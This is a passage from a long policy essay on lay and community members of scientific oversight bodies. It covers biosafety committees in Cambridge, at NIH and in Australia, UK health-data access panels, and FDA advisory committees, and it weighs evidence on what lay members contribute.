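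On 7 July 1976 the city council voted five to four for a temporary ban and a review board. *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who had campaigned on the issue, describes a three-month ban on P3 and P4 experiments only. But Scheffler thinks the ban covered all recombinant DNA work, and *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the American debate, gives its length as six months. The board took longer than three months to report, which may explain the different lengths.

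The board's nine members included a businessman who had been mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University who sympathised with Science for the People. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They learned the science over five months of meetings, in which they cross-examined experts from both sides. The board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

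Taken literally, that standard would have ruled out the research, but in January 1977 the board recommended letting it go ahead with more safeguards than NIH required. The board declined to discuss the philosophical questions about genetic engineering, which it thought were outside its remit. It also claimed an advantage over scientists, because its members had never worried that the universities might lose grants or good researchers. Although the members were describing themselves, the claim is believable because their careers didn't depend on the work.

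The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance in February 1977. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules required representatives of the laboratory technicians on each institution's biohazard committee and specific safety training for workers. Science for the People had surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others at MIT in spring 1976, and drew attention to poor training and a lack of clean places to eat.

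Recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, but nobody could be sure of that in 1976, and the board delayed useful research by only about seven months. About 90 communities around Boston had their own recombinant DNA rules by 2024, yet the area has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that companies came to value local rules because they made public opposition more predictable. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, so the cluster shows only that the rules were compatible with growth.

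Local rules also covered companies that NIH's rules did not. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen, a biotechnology company in Cambridge, poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company was then negotiating with the city over a larger plant, and its president sampled water from the sewers and answered officials' questions.

### Unaffiliated members and the national committee

Institutions that receive NIH support and do gene technology research must have an institutional biosafety committee, which approves experiments and checks that the containment is adequate. The committee must have at least five members. At least two of them must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment.

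Two outsiders out of five members is a larger share than American law requires on the boards that review research on people. But the biosafety rule doesn't require a non-scientist, so virologists from a nearby college could fill both seats.

The national committee once had a stronger lay element. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in the mid-1970s with only scientists as members. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, ordered it to add non-scientists. The National Library of Medicine recounts that Paul Berg, who had organised the Asilomar meeting, and several other scientists protested because they feared laymen would not understand the issues. One of the new members, the politician Ray Thornton, went on to chair the committee. Later charters required fewer people from outside the relevant sciences, as the table shows.

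| Date of rule | Voting members | Seats for people from outside the relevant sciences |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 25 | About a third |
| 2011 | Up to 21 | At least four |
| 2025 | Up to 25 | None required |

The four seats in NIH's *RAC Charter* (2011) were for people who knew about fields such as ethics, law, public attitudes or laboratory safety, so a safety engineer could fill one. The 2025 charter lists similar fields but requires members from them only "as needed". Of the 14 members NIH lists under that charter, 13 have a PhD, a medical degree or a law degree, and the other chairs the board of an Alaskan foundation.

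The committee also lost its main job, reviewing gene therapy trials. It reviewed its first in 1989, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. After 2016, it received only trials that local committees found to meet set criteria. NIH (2019) ended the committee's review of individual trials, arguing that gene therapy was getting federal scrutiny that other clinical research did not. NIH then renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and gave it broader questions to consider.

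The government appears to have closed the committee in 2025, though the records conflict. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, dates the closure to June 2025 and cites a federal database that lists cost-cutting as the reason. The members had learned of the closure by email in May, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, and they met for what they understood to be the last time in September 2025. But in August 2026 the committee's NIH web page, *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee*, still carried a charter that NIH had filed five days before that meeting. The charter puts the committee's annual cost at about $421,000, including staff.

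On 29 September, NExTRAC's members presented a draft report on how to involve the public in clinical research (NIH, *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda*, 2025), and NIH's director praised it.

### Whether the local committees meet and publish

The local committees remain, but there is little systematic evidence on how well they work. The best-known check dates from 2004, when the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes. It reported that many could not produce useful records and that some rarely met. The group opposed the growth of research on biological weapons defence, but asking for minutes was a fair test because NIH's rules required institutions to provide them on request.

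The Sunshine Project's requests later exposed a serious failure at Texas A&M University. In 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a high-containment laboratory. The law required the university to report the infection to the federal government, but it did so only in 2007, after the group used its right to see the university's records. The government suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

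NIH has since made documents easier to get. On 1 June 2025, it began publishing the names and roles of all committee members and requiring institutions to post the minutes of any meeting held from that day (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). Institutions may redact sensitive or proprietary information but not the name of the scientist in charge, according to UCLA (2025).

Two early sets of minutes give outsiders only limited information. Nova Southeastern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2025) records six voting members present on 13 June, only one of whom was unaffiliated. He was also the only voting member without a scientific role. The committee approved the first renewal by five votes to none, and the only entry under "Discussion" was that one member had not yet arrived. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025)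 records nine members at a meeting in July and no requests from the public to attend.

Two meetings out of thousands can't show how committees behave in general. But anyone can now repeat the 2004 exercise without writing a letter. A researcher could count how often the unaffiliated members attend and check whether committees ask for more changes when they do. Minutes with as little detail as Nova's would make the second question hard to answer.

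On 19 August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines (*Request for Comment*, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. The table draws on NIH's comparison (2026).

| | Guidelines in August 2026 | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Also natural pathogens, toxins and prions, but no longer modified plants |
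| Unaffiliated members | At least two | At least two |
| Who approves an experiment | The committee | One member or a small group for listed lower-risk work; otherwise the committee |
| Minutes | Posted online | Posted online for at least five years, on a standard template |
| Incident reports | Available through freedom of information requests | Posted online |

The most important change for community members is that one committee member could approve some experiments alone. That member could be a scientist on the university's staff, and the unaffiliated members would hear about it only afterwards. This would reduce their influence less than it seems to, because the present guidelines do not cover some of the work on the list, such as research on natural microbes of moderate risk. Committees would also have more time to review dangerous work. Still, the draft could have required an unaffiliated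 member in each small group, which would have added very little burden.

### Australia's two committees

Under Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000, a single official, the Gene Technology Regulator, decides whether to license work with genetically modified organisms. Ministers from all Australian governments oversee the national scheme but cannot tell the Regulator whether to grant a particular licence.

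Two committees advise the Regulator. The Gene Technology Technical Advisory Committee, with up to 20 members, advises on the science and the risks. The minister chooses its members for their knowledge of fields such as molecular biology, ecology, virology or risk assessment. The Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee, with up to 12 members, advises on ethics, public consultation and matters of general concern. Parliament originally created separate ethics and community committees, then merged them through a 2007 amendment.

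The Act has no exclusion test for the ethics and community committee. It lists areas that members should know about, including consumer concerns, local government, religious practices, law and ethics. The list also covers issues relevant to biotechnology businesses and gene technology research, so the committee can include people from the regulated field.

The technical committee and the ethics and community committee share members to keep in touch. OGTR's *Gene Technology Technical Advisory Committee* (2026) lists Aanandini Ganesalingam, an agricultural researcher with experience in plant breeding and applied statistics, as the ethics and community committee's member on the technical committee in August 2026. Her background clearly equips her to follow the science, but it makes her an odd choice if the link is meant to bring an outsider's view to the technical committee.

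The government is reforming the Act. The National Gene Technology Scheme's *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* sets out a system that would match the type of permission to the level of risk and leave more of the detail to regulations. The government consulted on changes to the Act in September 2024 and on the regulations in early 2026. As of June 2026, the National Gene Technology Scheme had not finished drafting the bill. The 2026 consultation paper from the Australian Department of Health has a part on each committee, so ministers apparently mean to keep both.

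### Inside the technical committee or beside it

In the United States, outsiders sit on the same committee as the scientists, where they read and vote on the same applications. Australia gives them a separate committee, where they can discuss ethics without scientists outnumbering them. Neither this committee nor the scientists' technical committee makes decisions, but the Regulator must consult the technical committee on applications to release modified organisms into the environment, while the ethics and community committee generally advises when the Regulator or ministers ask.

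In 2003 the Regulator licensed Bayer and Monsanto to sell genetically modified canola, an oilseed crop, to farmers, after concluding that it was no riskier to people or the environment than ordinary canola. Most canola-growing states then banned it, largely because they feared losing export markets that wanted unmodified crops. Victoria and New South Wales kept their bans until 2008.

The Act lets the Regulator consider risks to health and the environment, but not to trade. Farmers on the technical committee could have asked how far pollen travels, but their main worry, trade, would have been irrelevant to the licence. A separate committee can at least raise that worry with ministers, who can change policy. Here state governments dealt with it, because their voters included the farmers. The canola dispute therefore slightly favours the separate committee, but it mostly shows that a seat is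 of little use for questions the law doesn't let the decision-maker consider.

Community members on American local committees have even less say over crops. The draft policy covers laboratory work and excludes field releases and modified plants, which other federal agencies regulate.

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University reported that they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus onto an early strain. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice in one experiment, while Omicron itself caused only mild illness. The hybrid was less deadly than the early strain, which had killed all the mice, but the news caused alarm. The university replied that its biosafety committee, which included local community members, and the city's public health commission had both approved the work. NIH officials said they should have heard about the experiment in advance.

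Here the mixed committee gave outsiders a vote before the experiment began. Australia's ethics and community committee would probably never have seen such an application, because the Act doesn't require the Regulator to consult it, or the public, about work that stays inside a laboratory. Under Australian Department of Health guidance on the reforms, institutions' own biosafety committees still have a role in checking proposed work, so local outsiders would have to influence decisions through them.

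In this case, the university cited its community members in its own defence, although the public couldn't tell whether they had asked any hard questions. A vote gives outsiders influence, but it also lets the institution share the blame with them. Under the 2026 draft, work on a newly designed virus would need NIH's approval as well as the local committee's if the standard safety manual didn't give a containment level for it. The decision would then depend less on the local committee, whose two unaffiliated members can't be expected to judge the dangers of a new virus for the whole country.

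Both designs limit what the public can see. The American draft encourages institutions to open their committee meetings only when this is consistent with privacy, commercial interests and national security, and institutions can redact the minutes before posting them. Australian applicants can ask the Regulator to keep commercial information confidential. It can also withhold a field trial's location if publishing it would probably lead to serious damage, for example by people who want to destroy the crop.

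Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a high-containment laboratory's weak points would help a thief. But it prevents the kind of check that worked at Texas A&M, where a campaigner asked for the records. The more an institution has to redact, the stronger the case for a community member on the committee who can read the full file. A separate committee could do the same job only if its members also saw the secret papers. That raises the question of whether they would need security clearance, which any AI body handling classified test results would also face.

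A community member who reads every document may still be unable to tell the neighbours what the documents contain. The member can vote against the experiment or insist that the minutes record an objection, but a redaction could hide the reasons. Community members therefore do the most good on dangerous research if the committee has to publish at least its votes, including how each unaffiliated member voted. The American draft's rules on membership and on posting minutes do not expressly require that.

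## Lay members on committees that control access to health data

Community members on a biosafety committee may occasionally see confidential information, but confidentiality is central to the work of committees that control access to health records. British committees of this kind have had lay members for more than a decade.

### Using records without consent

A doctor who gives a patient's records to a researcher without consent normally breaches the common law duty of confidentiality. But asking every patient is often impossible. Voluntary Health Scotland, a charity network, gives two examples of useful research: looking for patterns across many breast screening images and finding what raises footballers' risk of dementia. Some patients in such studies will have moved or died, and those who answer a letter may differ from those who don't.

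The law in England and Wales allows researchers, companies and public bodies to use identifiable records for medical purposes without consent, if officials or ministers approve. Someone first has to judge how much the public will benefit, how far the project intrudes on privacy, and whether patients would expect this use of their records. Doctors and data specialists know more than lay people about the first two questions, but they have no special knowledge of what patients expect.

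The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind, a Google company, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The trust wrongly treated this as part of the patients' care, so it did not apply for approval to use the records without consent. In 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found that the trust had broken the law, partly because patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way.

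### The Confidentiality Advisory Group

The Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) considers about 150 applications a year. According to the Health Research Authority's *Information for potential Confidentiality Advice Group members*, it asks:

- why the applicant can't get consent or use anonymised data;
- whether the benefit to patients outweighs the use of identifiable information;
- whether the applicant has asked patients and the public if the use is acceptable;
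- how patients will find out about the project and opt out.

The CAG only advises. Health Research Authority staff decide on research applications, and the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care decides on all others, such as those for audits. The authority also runs the CAG, but it has little stake in the outcome because it isn't the one requesting the records.

In early 2026 the Health Research Authority's *CAG members* listed 23 members of the Confidentiality Advisory Group and marked four as lay, including the vice-chair. The group's minutes record another member as lay, so at least five of the 23 were lay. Each meeting must include a lay member, according to *NHS Confidentiality Advisory Group*, a summary by Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for the public to have more say over data.

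The CAG defines lay members mainly by their experience of healthcare as patients, service users or carers. They have the same role as the expert members, and each member leads on some applications. That removes an obstacle that Lidz and colleagues found on American review boards, where community members were rarely the primary reviewer. The work is demanding, though, because members must attend at least seven four-hour meetings a year, all in working hours, and spend three or four hours reading for each meeting.

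Lay members don't represent any group, but the authority suggests that members think about "how decisions might appear or feel to a patient". Dan Roulstone, the lay vice-chair, also says in the Health Research Authority's *Meet our new Confidentiality Advisory Group Chair and Vice Chair* (2026) that a lay voice helps the group judge the public interest and check that applicants explain themselves clearly. Roulstone is a management consultant who has held senior posts in the public sector, so the CAG, like the HFEA, has put an experienced professional from another field in a leading lay role.

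The Confidentiality Advisory Group published minutes of 18 full meetings in 2025, and Health Research Authority guidance allows outsiders to observe meetings. The minutes set out what the group asked applicants, whereas ethics committee minutes stay private.

### One application in the minutes

The University of Oxford submitted application 25/CAG/0006 for the UK Colorectal Cancer Intelligence Hub, which brings together existing data on bowel cancer patients. The CAG gave the application provisional support, so the university had to supply more information before the group would give its final advice.

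A sub-committee considered the university's reply in March 2025. The Health Research Authority's *Minutes of the meeting of the Sub Committee of the Confidentiality Advisory Group* (2025) list four members present: the chair at the time, Tony Calland, and three lay members. Lay people were a small minority of the whole group, but they were three of the four members who checked whether the applicant had met the group's requests.

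This may only reflect who was available that month. But it is a sensible use of lay members, because two of the CAG's standard questions concern what patients think and what they will be told. A lay person can judge whether a poster or a website explains the project clearly. If the group had asked about the statistical need for full postcodes, it would have needed a different sub-committee.

The authority classed the hub as a non-research application, so the final decision belonged to the Secretary of State. The minutes record who gave the advice but not which member raised which point, so they are better evidence of what the group cared about than of what its lay members contributed.

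### The dispute over NHS England's advisers

An organisation that holds records isn't obliged to release them when someone gets approval to use them. Until 1 February 2023, NHS Digital, a separate public body, held England's national health data sets, and the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD) advised it on who should have them. NHS England, which runs the health service, then absorbed NHS Digital and replaced IGARD with the Advisory Group for Data (AGD).

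The number of lay advisers seems to have changed little. According to the minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2023), seven independent advisers met under IGARD's former chair eight days after the merger, and two of them were lay. In April 2026, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD) members* listed 11 members: two lay members, five independent specialists, three NHS England staff and an independent chair.

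Critics of the merger objected to the advice going to NHS England, which plans and pays for services and so wants to use the data itself. Kingsley Manning, a former chair of NHS Digital, called the merger a step backwards for patients' rights over their data. NHS England's *AGD minutes 22 February 2024* (2024) show that the new group still had no agreed terms of reference a year after the merger. Its NHS England participants were not then formally part of any consensus, but they have since become full members.

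Jon Fistein, the group's chair since early 2026, replies in *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data* that independent challenge is part of the group's design. The chair must be independent, and none of the independent members is an NHS England employee. The new ones joined through open public recruitment. Fistein also sat on IGARD, so he can compare the two groups, but he is not a neutral judge of the one he chairs.

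NHS England's staff hold only three of the 11 seats, which partly supports him. IGARD wasn't fully independent of the data holder either, because it was NHS Digital's own advisory group and its advice wasn't binding. The critics have a stronger argument about the holder's interests. NHS Digital mostly collected and supplied data for others, whereas NHS England now recruits the people who advise on its own use of data, including the lay members.

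The attendance rules are a clearer weakness for lay membership. A meeting needs five members, including at least three independent members and two of the three NHS England staff, according to the terms quoted in NHS England's *AGD minutes 26th June 2025* (2025). None of the five has to be lay. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026) lists six members at the meeting of 4 June 2026, none of them lay. Both lay members also missed the meeting of 23 April, judging by NHS England's *AGD minutes 23rd April 2026* (2026). A rule like the CAG's would prevent this, though with only two lay members the group might have to cancel meetings. Appointing a third or fourth would easily fix that.

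NHS England's *AGD minutes 16th April 2026* (2026) record that the group would stop saying whether it supported an application and would instead assess the risks and whether access was appropriate. Officials may find this kind of advice more useful, but outsiders could find it harder to count how often NHS England goes against it.

### Scotland's panel decides

Scotland's Public Benefit and Privacy Panel for Health and Social Care (HSC-PBPP) has more power than the English groups. The chief executives of Scotland's health boards have delegated decisions on data access to the panel, and its *Constitution and Terms of Reference* (2023) makes its committee's decision final.

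The panel has two tiers. Tier 1 consists of staff who specialise in handling health information, with no public representatives. They meet fortnightly and can approve an application only if they all agree. Tier 2 takes the harder cases. A smaller group of ten members, four of them public representatives, normally deals with these by correspondence. The full Tier 2 committee meets five times a year and sees only a small minority of applications.

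A single lay member can hold up an application in the smaller group. At least five members must reply, including two public representatives, and the group can approve an application directly only if nobody objects. If someone does, the panel's manager asks whether more information would resolve the objection. If strong objections remain, the application goes to the full committee.

In June 2025 the full committee had 16 members, according to HSC-PBPP's regularly updated *The Public Benefit and Privacy Panel for Health and Social Care* (2018). The four public representatives were a data analyst at a bank, a finance lecturer, a doctoral student in medical law and ethics, and a volunteer partner of a health inspectorate. The panel requires no qualifications of them, but HSC-PBPP's *Vacancies* says knowledge of subjects such as research, privacy law or database security would help. The committee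 can't do business without at least two public representatives.

The main limit on lay influence is that Tier 1 chooses which cases to pass on. Its criteria call for referral when there is no evidence of any benefit to patients or the public. An application that seems to benefit others, such as the researchers, more than the public gets only a middle rating, which doesn't trigger referral on that question. A company's request could easily get this rating, and a lay view would be especially useful in such a case. Tier 1 can still refer the case or ask the applicant for a better explanation.

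### The embryo regulator's register

The HFEA holds a register of fertility treatments that includes details identifying patients, their partners and their children. Researchers can apply to use it, but no lay member votes on their applications.

Under the HFEA standing orders of June 2026, a Register Research Panel made up entirely of the regulator's employees decides who gets access. At least five must attend, and they meet in private. An applicant who is refused can appeal to a two-person panel, made up of the chief executive and the official responsible for information risk.

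The Authority, which has a lay majority, acts as the Oversight Committee. It monitors the approvals, considers annual reports from the research establishments and receives an overview from the staff panel at least once a year. It can recommend changes to how the panels work, but it normally learns about individual decisions after the panel has made them.

| Body | Role | Lay members | Lay attendance rule | What it publishes |
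|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAG, early 2026 | Advises | At least 5 of 23 | One at each meeting | Minutes and registers of applications |
| AGD, April 2026 | Advises | 2 of 11 | None | Minutes |
| Scotland, Tier 1 | Decides | None | None | Register of approved applications |
| Scotland, Tier 2 full committee, June 2025 | Decides | 4 of 16 | Two | Minutes and the same register |
| HFEA's Register Research Panel, June 2026 | Decides | None | None | Plain-language summaries of projects |

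This is odd for a regulator with such strict rules about lay control. Staff know the register well, and the law limits what they can release. But the register's records can reveal, for example, that a child was conceived with donated sperm. Other bodies appoint lay members to consider questions such as whether families would accept a researcher reading these records. The HFEA could add two members of the Authority to the panel without changing the Act.

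### What members see and what they must keep secret

Lay members judge the application without needing to see anyone's medical history. CAG members receive the application form and supporting documents, and members of Scotland's smaller Tier 2 group also receive the evidence of Tier 1's discussions. Keeping secret material out of the decision would be harder at an AI safety institute, where the test results may themselves be secret.

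The papers can still contain a company's plans or a scientist's unpublished ideas. Under English law, anyone who knowingly receives information in confidence, including a lay member, can be liable for misusing it. The 1990 Act also makes it a crime for HFEA members and staff to disclose protected information from the HFEA's register, except where the Act allows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

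Lay members can generally take part in discussions of commercial secrets. The HFEA's standing orders allow the Authority to discuss commercially sensitive matters in a private session before its public meeting, and lay members take part as usual. Freedom of information law also lets public bodies withhold material if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests and the public interest favours secrecy. The public may therefore see less than lay members do, as with redacted biosafety minutes.

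Scotland's panel leaves most technical security questions to Tier 1. If researchers want to use data outside an accredited secure facility and nobody on the panel knows enough about IT security, the panel can ask a specialist. The lay members of Tier 2 can then concentrate on whether the project is worth the remaining risk.

These arrangements are designed to stop patient data leaking, so they are a weaker precedent for protecting state secrets. The Health Research Authority's published criteria for CAG members cover judgement, communication and time, but not security clearance. A committee that handled classified papers would have to vet its lay members, which takes time and could deter or exclude some of the people it most wanted.

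### Evidence and criticism

No one seems to have formally evaluated what lay members contribute to these committees, and most accounts come from people involved. Daniel McQueen, a public representative in Scotland from 2015 to 2021, wrote in testimonials published by HSC-PBPP (2021) that the panel "punches way above its weight". The panel uses these testimonials to recruit new members, so they were unlikely to include criticism.

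Connected by Data's *How can we ensure public data is shared in the public interest?* makes a more useful criticism, arguing in a case study that the CAG's lay members can't supply enough lived experience for every kind of research. Five people can't have had every illness between them, and a healthy retired manager may have little idea how someone with schizophrenia would feel about a stranger reading their notes. The CAG partly deals with this by expecting applicants to consult patients. Its lay members then have to judge whether the consultation was genuine, which is easier than guessing what the patients would have said.

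Researchers have a different complaint. *What's CAG got to do with it?* (Mwale, 2025) calls on the Health Research Authority to improve the application process, explain the group to more people and consider how its rules apply to very different kinds of research. The complaint is not about lay seats, but patients also lose out if a slow or confusing process delays a useful study.

As with American biosafety committees, a researcher could use the AGD's published minutes to compare the meetings that lay members attended with those they missed, for example by counting how often the group discussed public benefit or what patients had been told. The comparison would be imperfect, because lay members might choose to attend when the agenda interests them, but it would be better evidence than testimonials.

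### Changes in the UK and Europe

In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England. Fistein expects its responsibilities for data to move to the Department of Health and Social Care, and the AGD to continue its work during the transfer. The group would then advise a department run by ministers, so the argument about its independence is likely to resume.

The government and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research charity, also announced a Health Data Research Service in April 2025 to give researchers a single point of access to national data. By February 2026 it had a chief executive, who appears on the attendance list in NHS England's *Data Strategy Advisory Panel minutes February 2026* (2026). Lorna Fraser, who became the CAG's chair in autumn 2025, hopes the group can help shape these changes. She says applications increasingly involve very large data sets and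 often AI. Lay members will find it harder to tell what such a project would do with the records, because the applicant may not know in advance what a model will find.

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space requires each member state to have at least one health data access body, which will decide whether to issue permits for reusing health data for research and other purposes. The regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on reuse will apply from March 2029. It bans some uses, such as advertising, and generally gives people a right to opt out.

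The regulation requires the access bodies to cooperate with representatives of patients, data holders and data users, and to avoid conflicts of interest. It doesn't require a lay member on the body that makes the decision, so each country can choose whether to appoint one. The UK is outside the regulation.

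## What lay members are said to contribute, claim by claim

Supporters of lay seats tend to give several reasons at once. The Warnock committee appealed to both the public interest and public confidence. Others argue that lay members stop professionals from protecting their colleagues, or that lay members know things the experts don't. These four claims each need their own evidence. Lay members could make the public trust a board without changing any of its decisions, and someone who is good at standing up to doctors may not resemble the average citizen.

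Much of the evidence comes from two sets of committees. One set advises the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines Americans can buy. The other belongs to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on whether the NHS in England should pay for new drugs.

### Lay members check professional self-interest

1. Professionals on a regulator share interests with the people it regulates, and these interests affect their decisions.
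2. Lay members don't share those interests.
3. Lay members have enough votes or influence to change what the body decides.

If all three are true, a body with lay members will favour its own field less than a body without them.

Most members of the FDA's drug committees are doctors or scientists. A meeting normally also includes a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public, and a patient representative, who has the disease or cares for someone who does. The FDA makes the final decision but usually follows the committee's advice. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that the agency did so after 85% of 88 meetings.

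The evidence on whether members' financial interests affect their votes is mixed. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes on individual questions by 1,379 members. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, report that the 2014 study found a link between financial ties and voting for the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval. They found no such link in their own study of 476 votes on gastrointestinal drugs. But only 33 of those votes came from members with ties to the sponsor, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

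If doctors were too friendly to drug companies, consumer representatives should vote for approval less often than the doctors do. Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, tested this on a random sample of six of the FDA's 16 drug committees, using transcripts from 1998 to 2005.

| Voters | Votes cast | Share for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 288 | 73% |
| Scientists with a doctorate | 92 | 73% |
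| Doctors with a scientific degree | 89 | 80% |
| Consumer representatives | 36 | 75% |
| Patient representatives | 3 | 100% |

Consumer representatives voted almost exactly like doctors. But with only 36 votes, their true approval rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. Several also had nursing, public health or doctoral degrees, so they would not count as lay under some British tests. The comparison also can't show whether a representative's questions changed other people's votes.

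The similarity could mean that the doctors weren't biased, or that the consumer representatives went along with them. Zuckerman, who ran a non-profit group that campaigned on women's health, thought the second explanation more likely. Two thirds of the recommendations to approve a drug were unanimous, and members spoke of pressure to agree. Members of the arthritis committee cast 81 of their 83 recorded votes for approval. In 1999 the committee unanimously backed the painkiller Vioxx, which its manufacturer later withdrew because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

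The best objection to the claim is that lay members have interests too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 FDA drug committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. They did not test whether these ties affected votes. They probably undercounted the ties, because they treated a group as having no industry donors if they could not find a list of its donors.

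The reply is that this is a fault in the selection rules, which the FDA could change. The FDA looks mainly at members' own finances. A grant to a charity gives its volunteers a weaker motive to favor the company than owning shares in it would. Barring everyone with such links would also exclude many of the patients who know most about a disease. This is a reason to treat consumer and patient seats differently, since a patient seat exists partly for the patient's knowledge, while a consumer representative whose group depends on drug companies is not much of a check on them.

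Critics also argue that long service turns lay members into insiders. The nearest test, *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022), covers 49 meetings at which outside experts voted on medical devices. The odds that a member voted against approval rather than for it rose by about 10% with each further meeting the member had attended. The odds should have fallen if service had made members more sympathetic to industry. This is only weak evidence about lay members, who may come to depend on their colleagues more than experts do. The FDA may also have invited its tougher members back more often, which could also explain the rise.

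### How many lay members it takes to be heard

The median FDA drug committee in 2017 to 2021 had 15 members, so two lay members would hold 13% of the seats. Sociologists often call members of such a small minority tokens, because colleagues tend to treat them as examples of their group. The studies of American medical boards also found that public members had little effect when they were in a minority.

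The classic experiments on minorities suggest that the second lay member matters more than the first. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after everyone else in the room, secretly working for him, had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the majority 37% of the time, but only a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer.

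Two allies who speak up can also move a majority a little. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and his colleagues put two actors into groups of six and had them call blue slides green. The other four people called the slides green in about 8% of their answers when the actors did so every time, and in about 1% when the actors wavered.

These experiments asked questions about lines and colours that had obvious right answers. A consumer representative who disagrees with 13 specialists about a drug can't be nearly as sure of being right, so the majority may have more influence, and giving way may also be more reasonable.

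In a later experiment, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) put people into 94 groups of five, varied the number of women and had each group agree on how to redistribute income. Men generally spoke more and had more influence. The gap disappeared in groups with many women that decided by majority vote, and in groups with few women that had to be unanimous. Sex is not the same as lay status, but a small minority of lay members may likewise find it easier to be heard when the others can't outvote them. If so, seeking consensus, as the HFEA does, would help a lone outsider at the FDA, where members vote, more than it helps the HFEA's own lay members.

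Maisel-Campbell and colleagues found a similar pattern in the device panels. Experts who were neither doctors nor statisticians, such as engineers and bioethicists, spoke about 210 fewer words per meeting than doctors. The average member spoke about 1,250. Yet these experts' odds of voting against approval rather than for it were more than twice those of doctors. People from outside the dominant profession may disagree without saying much, which is a reason to count their votes as well as their words.

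Training might help lay members say more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leveraging AdComm Membership* found that the FDA had no set training for most new members beyond ethics and conflicts of interest. Some members who weren't doctors or scientists said they knew nothing about statistics or trial design. According to the Federation's *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*, the FDA has one committee made up entirely of patients, carers and their representatives. None of them is a token member, but the committee is separate from those that vote on drugs.

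### Lay members bring knowledge the experts lack

1. Some facts that matter to a decision are known mainly to people who live with its effects.
2. Lay members are such people.
3. The committee uses what they tell it.

There is good evidence that such knowledge exists. Lenhart's *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (2026) quotes FDA staff who said patient representatives had "a street sense" and raised questions nobody else would have. Lenhart wants the US government to appoint similar representatives of people affected by automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. They would advise on what error rate is acceptable and what counts as an incident. Patients already give the FDA similar advice on how much risk they would accept for a treatment.

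Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, collected this kind of knowledge through surveys, without giving anyone a committee seat. They showed members of the public short stories about harms AI could cause in the news media and asked who should do what to prevent them. After removing duplicates, they had 228 proposals, which a second group ranked. The study shows that lay people can produce and rank ideas about AI, but it doesn't show that experts would have missed those ideas.

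*Decision making in NICE single technological appraisals* (Hashem, Calnan and Brown, 2017) followed three drugs through NICE's appraisal process. It drew on 41 interviews, including one with a patient expert for each drug, and observations of nine meetings. Patient experts appear as witnesses and, unlike lay members, do not sit on the committee. Committee members said the witnesses helped them understand daily life with the disease. In one case, the chair argued for accepting a doubtful model of patients' quality of life, partly because a patient's account had been persuasive. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a patient changed a committee's reasoning.

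The weak point in the argument, as with the Confidentiality Advisory Group, is the assumption that the lay member has the relevant experience. *HTA decision-making for drugs for rare diseases* compared how countries decide which drugs to fund. Most countries appoint one or two patients to the committee, but these patients seldom have the disease in question because the same committee reviews every drug. Germany also adds patients with experience of the disease, who serve for that review only.

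A defender could reply that permanent lay members know something more general, such as what it is like to be ill, to wait for results or to misunderstand a leaflet, and that they can tell when a witness's evidence deserves more attention than it is getting. Both points are plausible, but a defender who makes them accepts that a witness is a better source of knowledge about a particular disease. The case for a permanent seat therefore has to rest on what the member does with the witness's evidence.

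### Technical judgements and the framing of questions

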